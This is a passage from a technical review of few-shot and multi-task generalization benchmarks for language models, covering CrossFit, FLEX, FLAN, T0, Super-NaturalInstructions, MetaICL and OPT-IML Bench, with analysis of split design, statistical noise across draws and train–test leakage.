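| Random | 35.06 | 28.50 | 22.69 | 25.90 |
| Classification only | 11.68 | 9.37 | 10.28 | 13.36 |
| Mixed | 11.82 | 9.69 | 13.75 | 14.34 |
| No classification | 11.91 | 9.33 | 11.20 | 14.14 |
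| Held-out inference | 16.94 | 12.30 | 12.33 | 14.46 |
| Held-out paraphrase | 18.21 | 17.90 | 21.57 | 19.72 |
| Held-out reading | 32.81 | 27.28 | 28.85 | 28.85 |
| Held-out multiple-choice | 12.20 | 4.69 | 6.73 | 7.67 |

Multi-task training beat MAML in all eight splits, which surprised Ye and colleagues, since MAML was designed for fast adaptation. They did not conclude that meta-learning is inferior, because memory limits had restricted them to one update in step 1 and they had not tuned the meta-learning methods thoroughly.

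Across all methods and splits, 51.47% of the test results improved by more than 5% relative to direct fine-tuning, 35.93% stayed within 5%, and 12.60% got worse by more than 5%. These results are not independent, because the same ten classification tasks appear in three splits and tasks that gained from one method tended to gain from the others (on the random split, the rank correlation between the gains from multi-task training and MAML was 0.66). The 5% threshold is also relative to the starting score, so a task that starts at 80 has to rise by more than 4 points to count as improved, while a rise of 0.03 is enough for one that starts at 0.5.

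The tasks on which performance fell included CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and a task that splits web addresses into words. Both resemble BART's pre-training, in which the model repairs damaged text. Ye and colleagues suspected that upstream training had made the model forget some of what it learned in pre-training, but they did not test this.

Giving each seen task eight times as many examples for upstream training raised the ARG on the held-out paraphrase split by only 4%. The amount of data for the unseen task had a larger effect. In tests on three tasks, upstream training still helped with up to about 2,000 examples of the unseen task, but on MNLI, a very large inference dataset, the advantage faded when the model trained on the full set.

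### How much of the 35% comes from a few tasks

Chan, Pieler and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Adaptation Works with UnpredicTable Data*, repeated the random split with BART-Base and multi-task training, and printed the score for each of the twenty unseen tasks. The ARG calculated from their table is 35.1%, counting CoLA as zero because its baseline was 0.0. Five of the tasks show how the average comes about:

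| Unseen task | Direct fine-tuning | Multi-task | Relative gain | Percentage points of ARG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA (trivia) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 140% | 7.0 |
| Yelp (review sentiment) | 40.6 | 93.5 | 130% | 6.5 |
| BREAK (splitting a question into steps) | 2.3 | 4.8 | 109% | 5.4 |
| RACE, high school exams | 16.5 | 32.4 | 96% | 4.8 |
| Amazon (review sentiment) | 79.4 | 92.1 | 16% | 0.8 |

The gain on Yelp is real and large. FreebaseQA and BREAK improved by a combined 3.2 points and the model still performed very poorly on both, yet they account for 12.4 of the ARG's 35.1 percentage points. Without them, the ARG would be 25%. The median relative gain over the twenty tasks is 15%, which better describes the gain on a typical task.

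This matters when later papers change the test set. *Eliciting and Understanding Cross-Task Skills with Task-Level Mixture-of-Experts* (Ye, Zha and Ren, 2022) used the random split with 18 unseen tasks instead of 20 and reported a 2.6% improvement in ARG over an ordinary multi-task model. That comparison is fair because both models were tested on the same 18 tasks. But the paper's ARG isn't comparable with the original 35.06%, because leaving out two tasks can move the average by much more than 2.6 points.

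The individual gains also differ greatly between the two runs of the random split, even though the averages almost coincide:

| Unseen task | Ye and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 1% | 58% |
| Quoref (reading) | 25% | 69% |
| RACE, high school exams | 27% | 96% |

The averages must therefore match partly by luck. The rerun also calls for some caution. Chan and colleagues report an average score of 49.1 for the multi-task model, but the twenty scores in their table average 55.0, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

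Twenty tasks are also a small sample for drawing conclusions about new tasks in general. The relative gains in the rerun range from −16% to 140%. If the twenty tasks were a random sample of all the tasks a user might care about, a 95% confidence interval for the average gain would run from about 12% to 58%. More few-shot draws would not narrow this interval much, because most of the variation is between tasks.

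A few tasks can also dominate an average of plain percentage-point gains. In their main experiments, which used a different model and 52 test tasks, Chan and colleagues found that a fifth of the tasks accounted for 60% to 80% of the total improvement. With one of their training sets, the mean gain was 5.6 points, the median 2.8 and the largest 43.0. Any such average is best read alongside the scores for each task, including the starting scores.

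### Why the splits don't measure distance between tasks

In the three classification splits, multi-task training did about equally well on classification with all three sets of seen tasks. If the categories reflected how close tasks are for a model, training on classification should have given clearly the best results. The eight splits therefore do not form a scale of generalization, and a model that succeeds at a held-out category has not necessarily generalized further than one that succeeds at the random split.

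This result led Ye and colleagues to call their categories flawed, since format and goal are only one aspect of how similar two tasks are. They also looked at tasks that appear in more than one split and found no consistent pattern. Multi-task training raised the score on RACE's high school exams by 27% in the random split but by 7% when the model had trained on no multiple-choice questions. On ARC, which is also multiple-choice, the random split gave the smaller gain (1%, compared with 6%). The random split had four times as many seen tasks, so even a consistent pattern would have been hard to interpret.

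The held-out splits can't be ranked against each other either, because they have different unseen tasks, starting scores and numbers of seen tasks. ARG is 32.81% for held-out reading and 12.20% for held-out multiple-choice, but this difference doesn't show that reading comprehension is closer than multiple-choice to the rest of question answering. Showing that a model generalized to "distant" tasks requires a measure of distance other than the builder's labels, and CrossFit does not provide one.

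Chan and colleagues turned tables from the web into 413,299 small tasks in which the model fills in one column from the others. Their main experiments trained a version of GPT-2 with MetaICL's method and tested it on MetaICL's test tasks, most of which come from CrossFit. Training on tables from Google's support pages raised the average score on 52 test tasks by 7.5 points, even though none of those tasks concerned software. Training on 40 ordinary language datasets raised it by 6.7 points. Very different training sets also tended to improve the same ten or so test tasks.

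They inferred that the model was mostly getting better at using examples in a prompt, whatever the subject. This is plausible and fits the earlier finding that much of UnifiedQA's advantage came from producing the right kind of answer. But the support pages were the best of about fifty narrow training sets they compared on the same test tasks, so the pages' lead over ordinary datasets is probably somewhat inflated.

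Human categories may describe part of what tasks share without predicting which seen tasks will help with which unseen ones. Ye, Zha and Ren trained a model with several alternative versions of each layer and let it learn which versions to use for each task. Some versions became strongly associated with classification, others with copying answers from a passage, and others with world knowledge, although the model had received no category labels.

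### Four kinds of transfer in FLEX

A few months after CrossFit, Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021), in *FLEX*, proposed a benchmark with 20 classification datasets and a more careful statistical design. They distinguished four kinds of transfer by what changes between upstream training and the test:

- **Class transfer.** The dataset is the same but the labels are new. A model learns to recognize news headlines about travel and religion, then has to recognize headlines about politics and weddings.
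- **Domain transfer.** The labels are the same but the texts are of a different sort. A model learns to judge whether one general English sentence follows from another, then does the same with sentences about science.
- **Task transfer.** The task itself is new. A model that has trained on sentiment, inference and topic labelling has to say what kind of answer a question calls for.
- **Pretraining transfer.** There is no upstream training, and the model goes straight to the test.

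These categories are easier to apply than CrossFit's because they refer to the labels and texts of particular datasets. They also indicate how strong a claim a result can support. Success at class transfer, for example, supports only the claim that a model can learn new labels for a familiar kind of text.

Bragg and colleagues tested a model they called UniFew, which rewrites every task as a multiple-choice question for UnifiedQA. The accuracies below are averages over the test datasets of each kind, with one to five examples per class:

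| Kind of transfer | Test datasets | No upstream training | With upstream training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 5 | 75.8 | 80.2 |
| Domain | 4 | 72.4 | 86.8 |
| Task | 3 | 54.3 | 62.4 |

Upstream training helped most when the model had already trained on the same labels with other texts. On new tasks the gain was smaller, averaging 8.1 points. It was 14.3 points on CoNLL (naming the type of an entity), 8.2 on Subj (telling facts from opinions) and 1.9 on TREC (naming the type of a question). Three datasets are too few to predict how much task transfer to expect elsewhere.

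Chan and colleagues also tested their web tables on FLEX. Training on the tables raised the overall average from 69.3 to 70.7, while training on FLEX's own training tasks raised it to 77.9. They attributed the difference to the deliberate overlap in subject and task type between FLEX's training and test tasks. So similarity between training and test tasks does matter, at least when they are close enough to share the same labels.

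FLEX also differs from CrossFit in the examples it provides. Half of its tests provide none, and the rest provide one to five per class, with the number varying between classes. Bragg and colleagues gave no development set for the test tasks, reasoning that a person with five labelled examples does not have another five to spare for tuning. They point out that tuning on extra data for each draw can greatly inflate scores. CrossFit's "16 examples per class" becomes 32 if we count the examples it uses for tuning.

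### How many draws and how many test examples

A few-shot score has two main sources of error. The few training examples may be unusually helpful or unhelpful, and the test examples may be unusually easy or hard. Averaging over more draws of training and test examples reduces both errors, but using more test examples per draw reduces only the second.

Researchers had divided their effort very differently. According to Bragg and colleagues, earlier evaluations used anywhere from one draw to 1,000, and CrossFit used five. Each draw requires a new round of fine-tuning, which took UniFew about 97 seconds, while one test answer took roughly a tenth of a second. They ran a simulation to find the best division for a given amount of computing:

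1. Pick a true average accuracy between 30% and 95%.
2. Give each draw its own accuracy, which varies around that average with a standard deviation of 5 points.
3. Mark each simulated test answer right or wrong with that probability.
4. Calculate a 95% confidence interval from the results and check whether it contains the true average.

They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of draws and test examples. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of the runs. With few draws it did so less often, and the rate came within one percentage point of 95% only with more than 60 draws, however large the computing budget.

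A standard formula explains why draws matter so much. With E draws, D test examples per draw, a standard deviation of σ between draws and an average accuracy of p, the standard error of the average is about

√(σ²/E + p(1 − p)/(E × D)).

The number of test examples appears only in the second term. With σ = 5 points, p = 70% and a total of 42,300 test answers, the standard error is 2.2 points if the answers are spread over 5 draws and 0.6 points if they are spread over 90. With 5 draws, the term for test examples is already tiny, so a bigger test set would barely reduce the standard error.

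Spreading the same answers over 1,000 draws would reduce the error to 0.3 points, but fine-tuning would then take about 27 hours per dataset. Bragg and colleagues looked for the point where extra computing time stopped being worthwhile. The shortest acceptable time for the whole benchmark was 36 hours on one graphics processor. Increasing it to 48 hours narrowed the confidence intervals by 13%, and further 12-hour increases narrowed them by 9%, then 7%, then less. They settled on 48 hours, which allows 90 draws with about 470 test examples each.

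CrossFit's computing budget was at least as large as FLEX's. At four hours per task, each method takes about 80 hours to run on the twenty unseen tasks. Much of that time went into trying nine settings for every draw. FLEX fixes the settings in advance and uses the computing for more draws.

The simulation's assumed standard deviation of 5 points between draws was somewhat optimistic. When Bragg and colleagues ran UniFew without upstream training, the standard deviation exceeded 5 points on 11 of the 12 test datasets and was typically near 8. With 90 draws, the 95% intervals were still usable, at 0.7 to 2.2 points either side of the average. With five draws and a standard deviation of 8, the interval would be about 10 points either side, more than the gain on new tasks from upstream training.

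Using only five draws is less of a problem for CrossFit than this suggests, for two reasons. First, CrossFit provides 16 examples per class, and more examples often mean steadier results. In a separate test of UniFew with 16 examples per class on five datasets, the standard deviation was 5.4 points on Subj but 1.5 or less on the other four. Second, an average over twenty tasks combines 100 draws, so much of the noise cancels out. Noise is a greater problem for single-task results and for ARG, where noise in one low baseline can affect the whole average.

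Bragg and colleagues also recommend that researchers use the same draws for all methods and publish the result for each draw, which takes no extra effort. Suppose one model scores 60, 70 and 80 on three draws and another scores 62, 73 and 81. The averages of 70 and 72 look indistinguishable given the spread, but the second model scored higher on every draw, by 1 to 3 points. Comparing the models draw by draw removes the variation they share.

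### What later work found about the spread between draws

The choice of examples can also decide the result when they go into the prompt and the weights don't change. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a model on questions about videos with one solved example in the prompt. Accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% depending on which of five examples the model saw. The example that a conventional single-draw evaluation would have used gave a gain of 16.1 points over no example. Across all five, the gain was 5.9 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With several examples in the prompt, the range shrank to about 4 points, excluding one faulty set.

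Choosing the examples deliberately can also make results more consistent. *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) compared ways to pick examples of insecure code, and random choice gave the highest variance over five runs. However, deliberate selection needs a larger pool of labelled examples, and a benchmark should count that pool as part of the data.

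More examples don't always reduce the spread. *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (2026) describes a test with five draws at each size from 1 to 50 examples, in which the standard deviation stayed near 1 point throughout. The model was frozen apart from a small added part, which may be why even one example gave a stable result.

Papers often report a spread "across seeds" without separating its causes. A seed can determine which examples the model gets, the starting values of any new weights, the order of training, or the random choices in generating answers. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) separates two of these for a model that finds objects in images. Retraining from three different starting points gave standard deviations of 12% to 43% of the average score. Testing one trained model three times gave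 at most 5%, so repeating only the test would have made the results look far more reliable than they were.

The balance reverses on very small test sets. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems, without retraining, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Two of the tests had only 30 and 40 problems, so one answer changed the score by about 3 points. *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the spread was largest with 50 to 100 test examples and levelled off at about 300. FLEX uses 470 per draw, well above 300, which supports the decision to use the rest of the budget for more draws.

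## Merging collections and holding out whole groups of tasks

A held-out dataset can still test a task the model has trained on. SNLI and MNLI are both large sets of sentence pairs, labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A model trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI is therefore doing the same task with new sentences. UnifiedQA's tests and CrossFit's random split both allow this overlap.

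From 2021, builders of larger collections therefore held out whole families of tasks. That deals with sibling datasets, but not with shared data. Two tasks from different families can contain the same questions, as SQuAD and QNLI do. Merging collections makes this more likely, because each one brings its own copies of the popular datasets. Three collections set the pattern:

| Collection | Held out for testing | Also kept out of training |
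|---|---|---|
| FLAN | One of 12 clusters at a time | Clusters that closely resemble the test cluster |
| T0 | Four of 12 task types | Datasets from GPT-3's evaluation |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 12 of 76 task types | Tasks from the same dataset as a test task |

### FLAN's clusters

Wei and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into clusters such as translation, sentiment and natural language inference (NLI), which includes SNLI and MNLI. They count a dataset as unseen only if the model has not trained on any dataset from a cluster that contains it. To test NLI, for example, they remove the whole NLI cluster, train on the rest, and test on the NLI datasets. For the next cluster, they start again from the base model.

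They also remove clusters that are too similar to the test cluster. They remove paraphrase detection when testing on NLI, and vice versa, presumably because two sentences with the same meaning also follow from each other. One cluster combines reading comprehension with commonsense reasoning, so they remove the separate clusters for both when testing on it.

Holding out whole clusters takes a lot of computation because each test cluster needs its own model, and training one took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given examples, but FLAN's published scores come from several models, so this result is about the training method rather than any single model.

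The clusters are not based on data sources, so holding out a whole cluster can still leave data from the same source in both training and test sets. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues held out NLI, commonsense reasoning and question answering without a passage, then added the seven remaining clusters to training one by one. The average test score rose with every addition except sentiment. However, one of the seven was reading comprehension, which includes SQuAD, and the tests included QNLI, which was built from SQuAD. QNLI was only one of 15 tests, so this overlap can explain little of the average gain.

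### T0's four task types

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* describes a design that needs less training. The BigScience researchers held out four task types at once and trained a single main model, T0, on 39 datasets of other types. The held-out types are NLI, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to), word sense disambiguation (working out which meaning of a word applies) and sentence completion. The researchers chose the first three because most people can do them without ever having practised them. They also held out sentence completion because it may be too similar to NLI.

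Unlike Wei and colleagues, they kept paraphrase detection in training, for two reasons. First, paraphrases must each follow from the other, while NLI tests only whether one sentence follows from another, and a manual review of two NLI datasets found almost no entailed sentences that were also paraphrases. Second, earlier work had found that training a model on paraphrases before training it on RTE, a small NLI dataset, lowered its RTE score.

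These reasons are inconclusive. Paraphrase detection also trains a model to compare two sentences and judge them, and practice in giving the right kind of answer can raise scores a lot, as UnifiedQA showed. The RTE result comes from models that went on to train on RTE itself, where they would have learned this anyway. T0 scored higher than FLAN on RTE and lower on ANLI, a harder NLI dataset, but the two models differ in size, architecture and prompts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the paraphrase data.

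Question answering is a bigger problem. The researchers thought it made more sense in principle to sort these datasets by content, since most people would consider a history exam and a physics exam different tasks whatever their format. But they sorted by format because they found no clear way to separate commonsense from other kinds of content. As a result, they trained T0 on Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset whose questions require coreference, although coreference was a held-out task type. They pointed out the same difficulty with ReCoRD, whose questions all amount to identifying what something refers to. They kept ReCoRD out of T0's training because it belongs to SuperGLUE, and considered it impractical to search every other question-answering dataset for such questions.

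Which task types are unseen also depends on the model version. T0+ adds GPT-3's evaluation datasets to the training data, and T0++ also adds most of SuperGLUE, including a coreference test. This leaves NLI as the only one of the four types that T0++ was not trained on.

### The source rule in Super-NaturalInstructions

In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) held out 12 task types containing 154 tasks, 119 in English and 35 involving other languages. They then removed every training task that came from the same dataset as a test task, which left 757 English tasks for training.

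Such a rule matters in this collection because contributors could turn one dataset into many tasks by using both its final answers and intermediate material, such as paraphrased questions or quality ratings. An earlier version of the collection had 61 tasks from only nine datasets.

By the published counts, the collection has 1,040 English tasks, of which 119 are used for testing and 757 for training. The rule therefore apparently removed about 164 tasks, or 18% of the 921 outside the test set. Later users can easily miss this. *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (2023) reuses the split and gives the total number of English tasks as 876, which counts only the training and test tasks.

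Losing 18% of the training tasks probably lowered the test score very little. Wang and colleagues found that the score grows by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training tasks doubles. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 after training on 128 tasks and 54.3 after training on all 757, or about 2.3 points per doubling. At that rate, the missing 164 tasks would have added less than one point. A builder can therefore exclude training tasks that share sources with the test tasks without lowering the score much.

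As worded, the rule would not necessarily catch two datasets with different names that go back to the same texts or questions.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much training on the test tasks raises scores. Their largest English model scored 62.0 on the unseen tasks, compared with 30.2 for its base model. Another copy of the base model, trained on up to 1,000 examples of each test task but on none of the test items, scored 74.3. A test task accidentally included in training under another name could therefore raise the score by about 12 points, even if no test items were repeated.

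### MetaICL's seven settings

Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, merged tasks from CrossFit and UnifiedQA into a collection of 142. Their aim was to train a model to learn from examples in its prompt. One training step goes like this:

1. Pick a seen task and draw 17 of its examples.
2. Write out 16 of them with their answers, followed by the input of the 17th.
3. Adjust the weights so that the correct answer to the 17th becomes more probable.

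At test time, the model gets 16 examples of an unseen task and a new input. It answers by rank classification, choosing the most probable option. The prompts contain no instructions or templates.

A variant called Channel MetaICL reverses the calculation. To classify a film review, it compares how probable the review's text is after the label "positive" and after "negative", and picks the label that gives the higher probability.

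Min and colleagues used seven settings. One trains on datasets with at least 10,000 training examples and tests on smaller ones, which imitates the situation where few-shot learning is usually wanted. Two use the same format in training and testing, and four change it. For each unseen task, they drew five sets of 16 examples and recorded the average and worst scores. The table gives the means over all unseen tasks, with the worst case in brackets. The model is GPT-2 Large (770 million parameters). The untrained version gets the same examples and uses channel scoring, while the multi-task version was trained on the seen tasks but gets no examples.

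| Setting (seen → unseen tasks) | Untrained | Multi-task | MetaICL | Channel MetaICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large to small datasets (61 → 26) | 43.1 (38.5) | 35.6 | 43.3 (41.7) | 49.1 (46.8) |
| Classification to classification (43 → 20) | 46.3 (40.3) | 37.3 | 43.4 (39.9) | 50.7 (48.0) |
| Other formats to classification (37 → 20) | 46.3 (40.3) | 36.8 | 38.1 (31.8) | 50.6 (48.1) |
| Question answering to question answering (37 → 22) | 40.8 (38.1) | 45.7 | 46.0 (44.8) | 44.9 (43.5) |
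| Other formats to question answering (33 → 22) | 40.8 (38.1) | 36.0 | 38.5 (36.8) | 41.9 (40.5) |
| Other tasks to NLI (55 → 8) | 39.9 (34.8) | 40.7 | 49.0 (44.8) | 54.6 (51.9) |
| Other tasks to paraphrase (59 → 4) | 45.4 (40.9) | 30.6 | 33.1 (33.1) | 52.2 (50.3) |

Channel MetaICL beat the untrained model in all seven settings, by 1 to 15 points. Ordinary MetaICL did worse than the untrained model in four of them, so much of the success depends on the channel scoring.

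Training also made the model less sensitive to which examples it was given. In the first setting, the untrained model's worst draw of examples scored 4.6 points below its average, compared with 2.3 points for Channel MetaICL. These worst cases are comparable only with others based on five draws, since more draws would usually turn up a worse set.

On paraphrase detection, ordinary MetaICL scored 33.1 both on average and in the worst case, so the choice of examples seems to have made no difference. These scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. On a task with two classes of equal size, a model that always predicts the same label scores 33.3, so MetaICL was probably predicting one label regardless of its examples.

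In two pairs of MetaICL's settings, both settings test on the same unseen tasks, which makes them easier to interpret than most of CrossFit's splits. Training on question answering instead of other formats raised MetaICL's score on unseen question-answering tasks from 38.5 to 46.0. Channel MetaICL did equally well on unseen classification tasks whether it trained on classification or other formats. Some of these scores may be too high, because the printed task lists include a few datasets in both the training and test tasks of a split.

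Min and colleagues describe the settings that change the format as having no overlap in format or required abilities. For NLI, this separation is less strict than FLAN's. The 55 seen tasks include four paraphrase datasets and fact-checking datasets such as TabFact, in which the model judges whether a table supports a statement. Under FLAN's rule, the NLI tests would not count as unseen after training on these datasets.

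### Whether the models learned the tasks from the examples

Another experiment by Min and colleagues replaced label words such as "positive" and "negative" with random English words, so a model could learn what each label meant only from the examples. In the classification setting, MetaICL fell from 43.4 to 30.1 and Channel MetaICL from 50.7 to 36.5, compared with 36.0 for random guessing. The models had evidently relied on the ordinary meaning of the labels. When training also used random labels, MetaICL scored 43.5 on random labels, so a model can learn to use the examples alone, though not yet very well.

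All of MetaICL's tests provide a list of permitted answers. Iyer and colleagues later tried this kind of training on a model with 30 billion parameters and included tasks that require free text. In one version, the five-example score fell from 79.9 to 67.6 on detecting stereotypes and from 55.9 to 36.5 on word analogies because the model had overfitted to the three line breaks that separated the examples in training. With two line breaks in the test prompts, the scores recovered to 81.2 and 55.8. A low score on a held-out category can thus result from a detail of the prompt unrelated to the category.

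### Why the unseen-domain scores are hard to read

Min and colleagues also report separate scores for unseen tasks whose domain, or subject area, is absent from training. Examples are finance, poetry, climate and medicine. One would expect these tasks to be harder, but in three settings MetaICL's score on them is much higher:

| Setting | MetaICL, all | MetaICL, new domains | Channel, all | Channel, new domains |
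|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large to small datasets | 43.3 | 35.3 | 49.1 | 47.7 |
| Classification to classification | 43.4 | 32.3 | 50.7 | 41.9 |
| Other formats to classification | 38.1 | 28.1 | 50.6 | 48.0 |
| Question answering to question answering | 46.0 | 69.9 | 44.9 | 57.9 |
| Other formats to question answering | 38.5 | 48.3 | 41.9 | 47.2 |
| Other tasks to NLI | 49.0 | 80.1 | 54.6 | 62.0 |
| Other tasks to paraphrase | 33.1 | 34.0 | 52.2 | 51.0 |

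In the NLI setting, MetaICL scores 49.0 on all targets and 80.1 on those in new domains. The first score is an average over eight datasets, and only one of them, SciTail, appears to be in a new domain. SciTail is based on school science questions and has two labels, while several of the others have three, so it is easier to do well on by chance. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that an unfamiliar subject makes inference easier.

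Based on the published averages, MetaICL scored 44.6 on the seven NLI datasets other than SciTail. SciTail also accounts for most of MetaICL's apparent advantage over the multi-task model on NLI. The average gain across all eight datasets was 8.3 points, and 5.8 of those came from SciTail, where MetaICL led by 46.6 points (80.1 compared with 33.5). On the other seven, the average gain was only 2.8 points. The multi-task model's 33.5 is again close to what a model gets by always giving the same answer, so part of the gain on SciTail may come from the model starting to use both labels.

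SciTail also reverses the ranking of the two variants. Ordinary MetaICL beat Channel MetaICL by 18 points on SciTail but trailed it by 9 on the rest.

Comparing each model with the untrained one on the same tasks is more informative. In the first three settings, the untrained model's scores on new domains are identical, so these settings presumably use the same four datasets, on poems, climate, medicine and finance. Channel MetaICL gained 8.1, 2.3 and 8.4 points on these datasets, compared with 6.0, 4.4 and 4.3 on all targets. The gains were not consistently smaller on new domains, but four datasets are weak evidence. A proper test would keep the targets fixed and train one model with data from their domain and another without it.

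### Merging eight collections into OPT-IML Bench

The problems of merging arose on a larger scale with OPT-IML Bench, which has 1,991 tasks. Iyer and colleagues started from Super-NaturalInstructions and added PromptSource, FLAN, CrossFit, T5's tasks, ExT5's collection, a set of tasks about tables and databases, and 14 datasets with written-out reasoning.

To remove repeats, Iyer and colleagues kept tasks from CrossFit, T5 and ExT5 only if no other collection contained them. These three collections have short labels instead of proper instructions, so their version of a task was the least useful. Iyer and colleagues made an exception for T5's version of a news summarization dataset, which they kept for its quality although other collections include it. They wrote a simple instruction for each task they kept from these three collections.

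Iyer and colleagues did not remove repeats among the remaining collections, since different wordings of the same task are useful in training. COPA, for example, remained in three versions. When scoring, they first averaged the scores for the different versions of each task, so that COPA didn't count several times.

Keeping several versions of a dataset makes it harder to hold out. FLAN's version of COPA is not a held-out test if the model has trained on PromptSource's version, so the builder has to find and hold out every version. This requires one system of categories for all eight collections.

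Iyer and colleagues mostly adopted the 76 task types of Super-NaturalInstructions. They merged labels that meant nearly the same thing, such as "hate speech detection" and "toxic language detection". Where another collection made finer distinctions, as CrossFit does within question answering, they used the broader category. The merged system has more than 100 categories.

They unified the labels carefully only for the evaluation tasks, and the figure of 93 training categories is an estimate from the original labels. A task from a held-out category could therefore stay in training under another name, so they also searched the full collection by hand for such tasks.

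Some tasks have no clear category. Iyer and colleagues point out that detecting toxic language can be phrased as an NLI task. They also filed WinoBias, a dataset about gender and occupations, under stereotype detection, while the BigScience researchers call it a coreference task. The choice did no harm here because both categories were held out.

Merging collections can also undo earlier hold-outs. Wang and colleagues held out 12 task types, but only three of them are completely absent from OPT-IML's training data, so a direct comparison of OPT-IML with their model on new task types can use only those three.

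### Results at the three levels

OPT-IML Bench tests new categories, new tasks and new examples separately. The training split has 1,545 tasks, the validation split 35 and the test split 87. In one experiment, Iyer and colleagues varied the number of training tasks and kept the seen test tasks in every version. Their 30-billion-parameter model produced these scores, first without examples and then with five:

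| What is new | Test | 16 training tasks | 1,531 training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The category | Cause and effect | 17.1 / 50.3 | 62.1 / 59.6 |
| The task | Question answering (RACE) | 15.3 / 24.4 | 65.1 / 58.0 |
| The examples only | Question answering (SQuAD) | 86.8 / 84.3 | 86.4 / 81.5 |

Training on more tasks greatly improved performance on unseen tasks but did not improve it on seen ones. On cause and effect, the gain was 45 points without examples in the prompt but only 9 with five examples. Examples already show what an answer looks like, so most of the larger gain probably came from the model learning to follow the instruction and answer in the right form. On RACE, the gain was still 34 points with examples, perhaps because the larger training set contained many other question-answering tasks. This is only weak evidence that familiar categories benefit more, because the two tests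 also differ in other ways.

OPT-IML's lead over FLAN doesn't seem to come from training on tasks similar to the test tasks. On 15 of FLAN's tests, the largest OPT-IML model averaged 65.7 without examples, and FLAN averaged 62.3. Four of these tests are question-answering tasks for which OPT-IML had trained on others of the same category, while FLAN had trained on nothing from the test cluster. OPT-IML led by only 0.9 points on those four, but by 4.4 on the 11 tests from categories that were completely held out. The models differ in size and pre-training, so the lead can't be credited to OPT-IML's larger collection alone.

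### The leakage check in OPT-IML Bench

Iyer and colleagues also adopted the principle of Wang and colleagues that training and evaluation tasks must not come from the same source. They checked it by searching for copied text:

1. Take one training task and one evaluation task, and fill the examples of each into their templates.
2. Find the examples that share any 13-gram, a run of 13 consecutive words or tokens, with the other task.
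3. Calculate what share of the evaluation examples this affects.
4. If the share is above 1%, have a person examine the pair and decide whether training on one task could unfairly help with the other.
5. If it could, remove one of the two tasks.

Step 4 produced about 14,000 pairs. The final splits have 1,545 training tasks and 122 others, which make roughly 188,000 possible pairs, so about one pair in 13 needed a human decision. At a minute each, one person would need nearly six working weeks and could read only a few examples from each task.

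It is often reasonable to keep pairs that share only a broad resource, such as Wikipedia, and have unrelated outputs. Suppose a training task is to name the topic of the passage about Tesla's turbine, and an evaluation task is to give the turbine's speed without the passage. The training input contains the answer, but Iyer and colleagues trained their model to predict only the outputs, so it probably learned little of the passage's content. The same page may well have been in the base model's pre-training data too. Excluding every pair that shares Wikipedia text would also remove a large part of the available datasets.

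But outputs can look unrelated when they aren't. Suppose the training task asks how fast the turbine ran, with the output "16,000 rpm", and the evaluation task asks whether it ran faster than 10,000 rpm, with the output "yes". One task outputs numbers and phrases and the other only "yes" or "no", but the first answer still settles the second question. A reviewer would have to compare individual questions about the same passage to notice this.

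The 1% threshold also applies to each pair of tasks separately, so it can miss overlap spread across many training tasks. Suppose 50 training tasks each overlap with a different 0.9% of an evaluation task. No pair reaches the threshold, so nobody checks them, yet 45% of the evaluation examples have a match somewhere in the training data. This extreme case is unlikely, but with more than 1,500 training tasks, small overlaps can add up. Comparing each evaluation task with all the training tasks together would reveal the total. The search also misses reworded questions and items shorter than 13 words.

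The check's effect is hard to judge because its description does not separate tasks removed for leakage from those dropped for other reasons. The splits contain at most 1,667 of the 1,991 tasks, so at least 324 were dropped. QNLI may have been removed for leakage. It belongs to FLAN's NLI cluster but is missing from the NLI results that Iyer and colleagues report for FLAN's tests, and their model trained on SQuAD, the dataset QNLI was built from.

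## How the same data ends up on both sides of a split

A text search like the one Iyer and colleagues ran is only possible once someone has downloaded and formatted every dataset. Much of the overlap is visible before that, in a collection's task lists. It arises in five main ways:

- The same dataset appears under two names.
- Two tasks use the same texts but ask for different labels.
- Someone made one dataset by altering or converting another.
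- Two datasets ask different questions about the same passages.
- A dataset's own training and test sets contain the same items.

During training, a model may have seen the test answers, the test texts without their answers, or only other problems of the same kind.

### An audit of MetaICL's task lists

Min and colleagues state that none of MetaICL's seven settings has any overlap between training and unseen tasks, and Min and colleagues repeat this in the instructions for their code. An appendix to the paper names the tasks in each setting and cites a source for each dataset, so readers can check the claim. Comparing the names and then the citations on the two sides turns up these cases:

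| Setting | Training tasks | Unseen tasks | What the two sides share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other tasks to NLI | SICK | SICK | The dataset |
| Other tasks to NLI | WSC | WNLI | The source of the sentences |
| Question answering to question answering | WinoGrande XL | WinoGrande | The dataset, but probably no test items |
| Classification to classification | Four ETHOS labels | Three other ETHOS labels | The comments |
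| Classification to classification | Three stance topics from TweetEval | Two other stance topics | The labels, but not the tweets |
| Other formats to classification | Yelp star ratings | Yelp positive/negative | The source of the reviews, perhaps the reviews themselves |

SICK is the only task with the same name on both sides of a split, so checking names alone would find only one problem. In the other three settings, no dataset appears on both sides, although the large-to-small setting divides TweetEval's tasks between them. SQuAD and QNLI are never on opposite sides.

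SICK's double appearance may be a mistake in the appendix, and the only way to confirm what the model trained on is to check the split files that the training script reads.

### One dataset under two names

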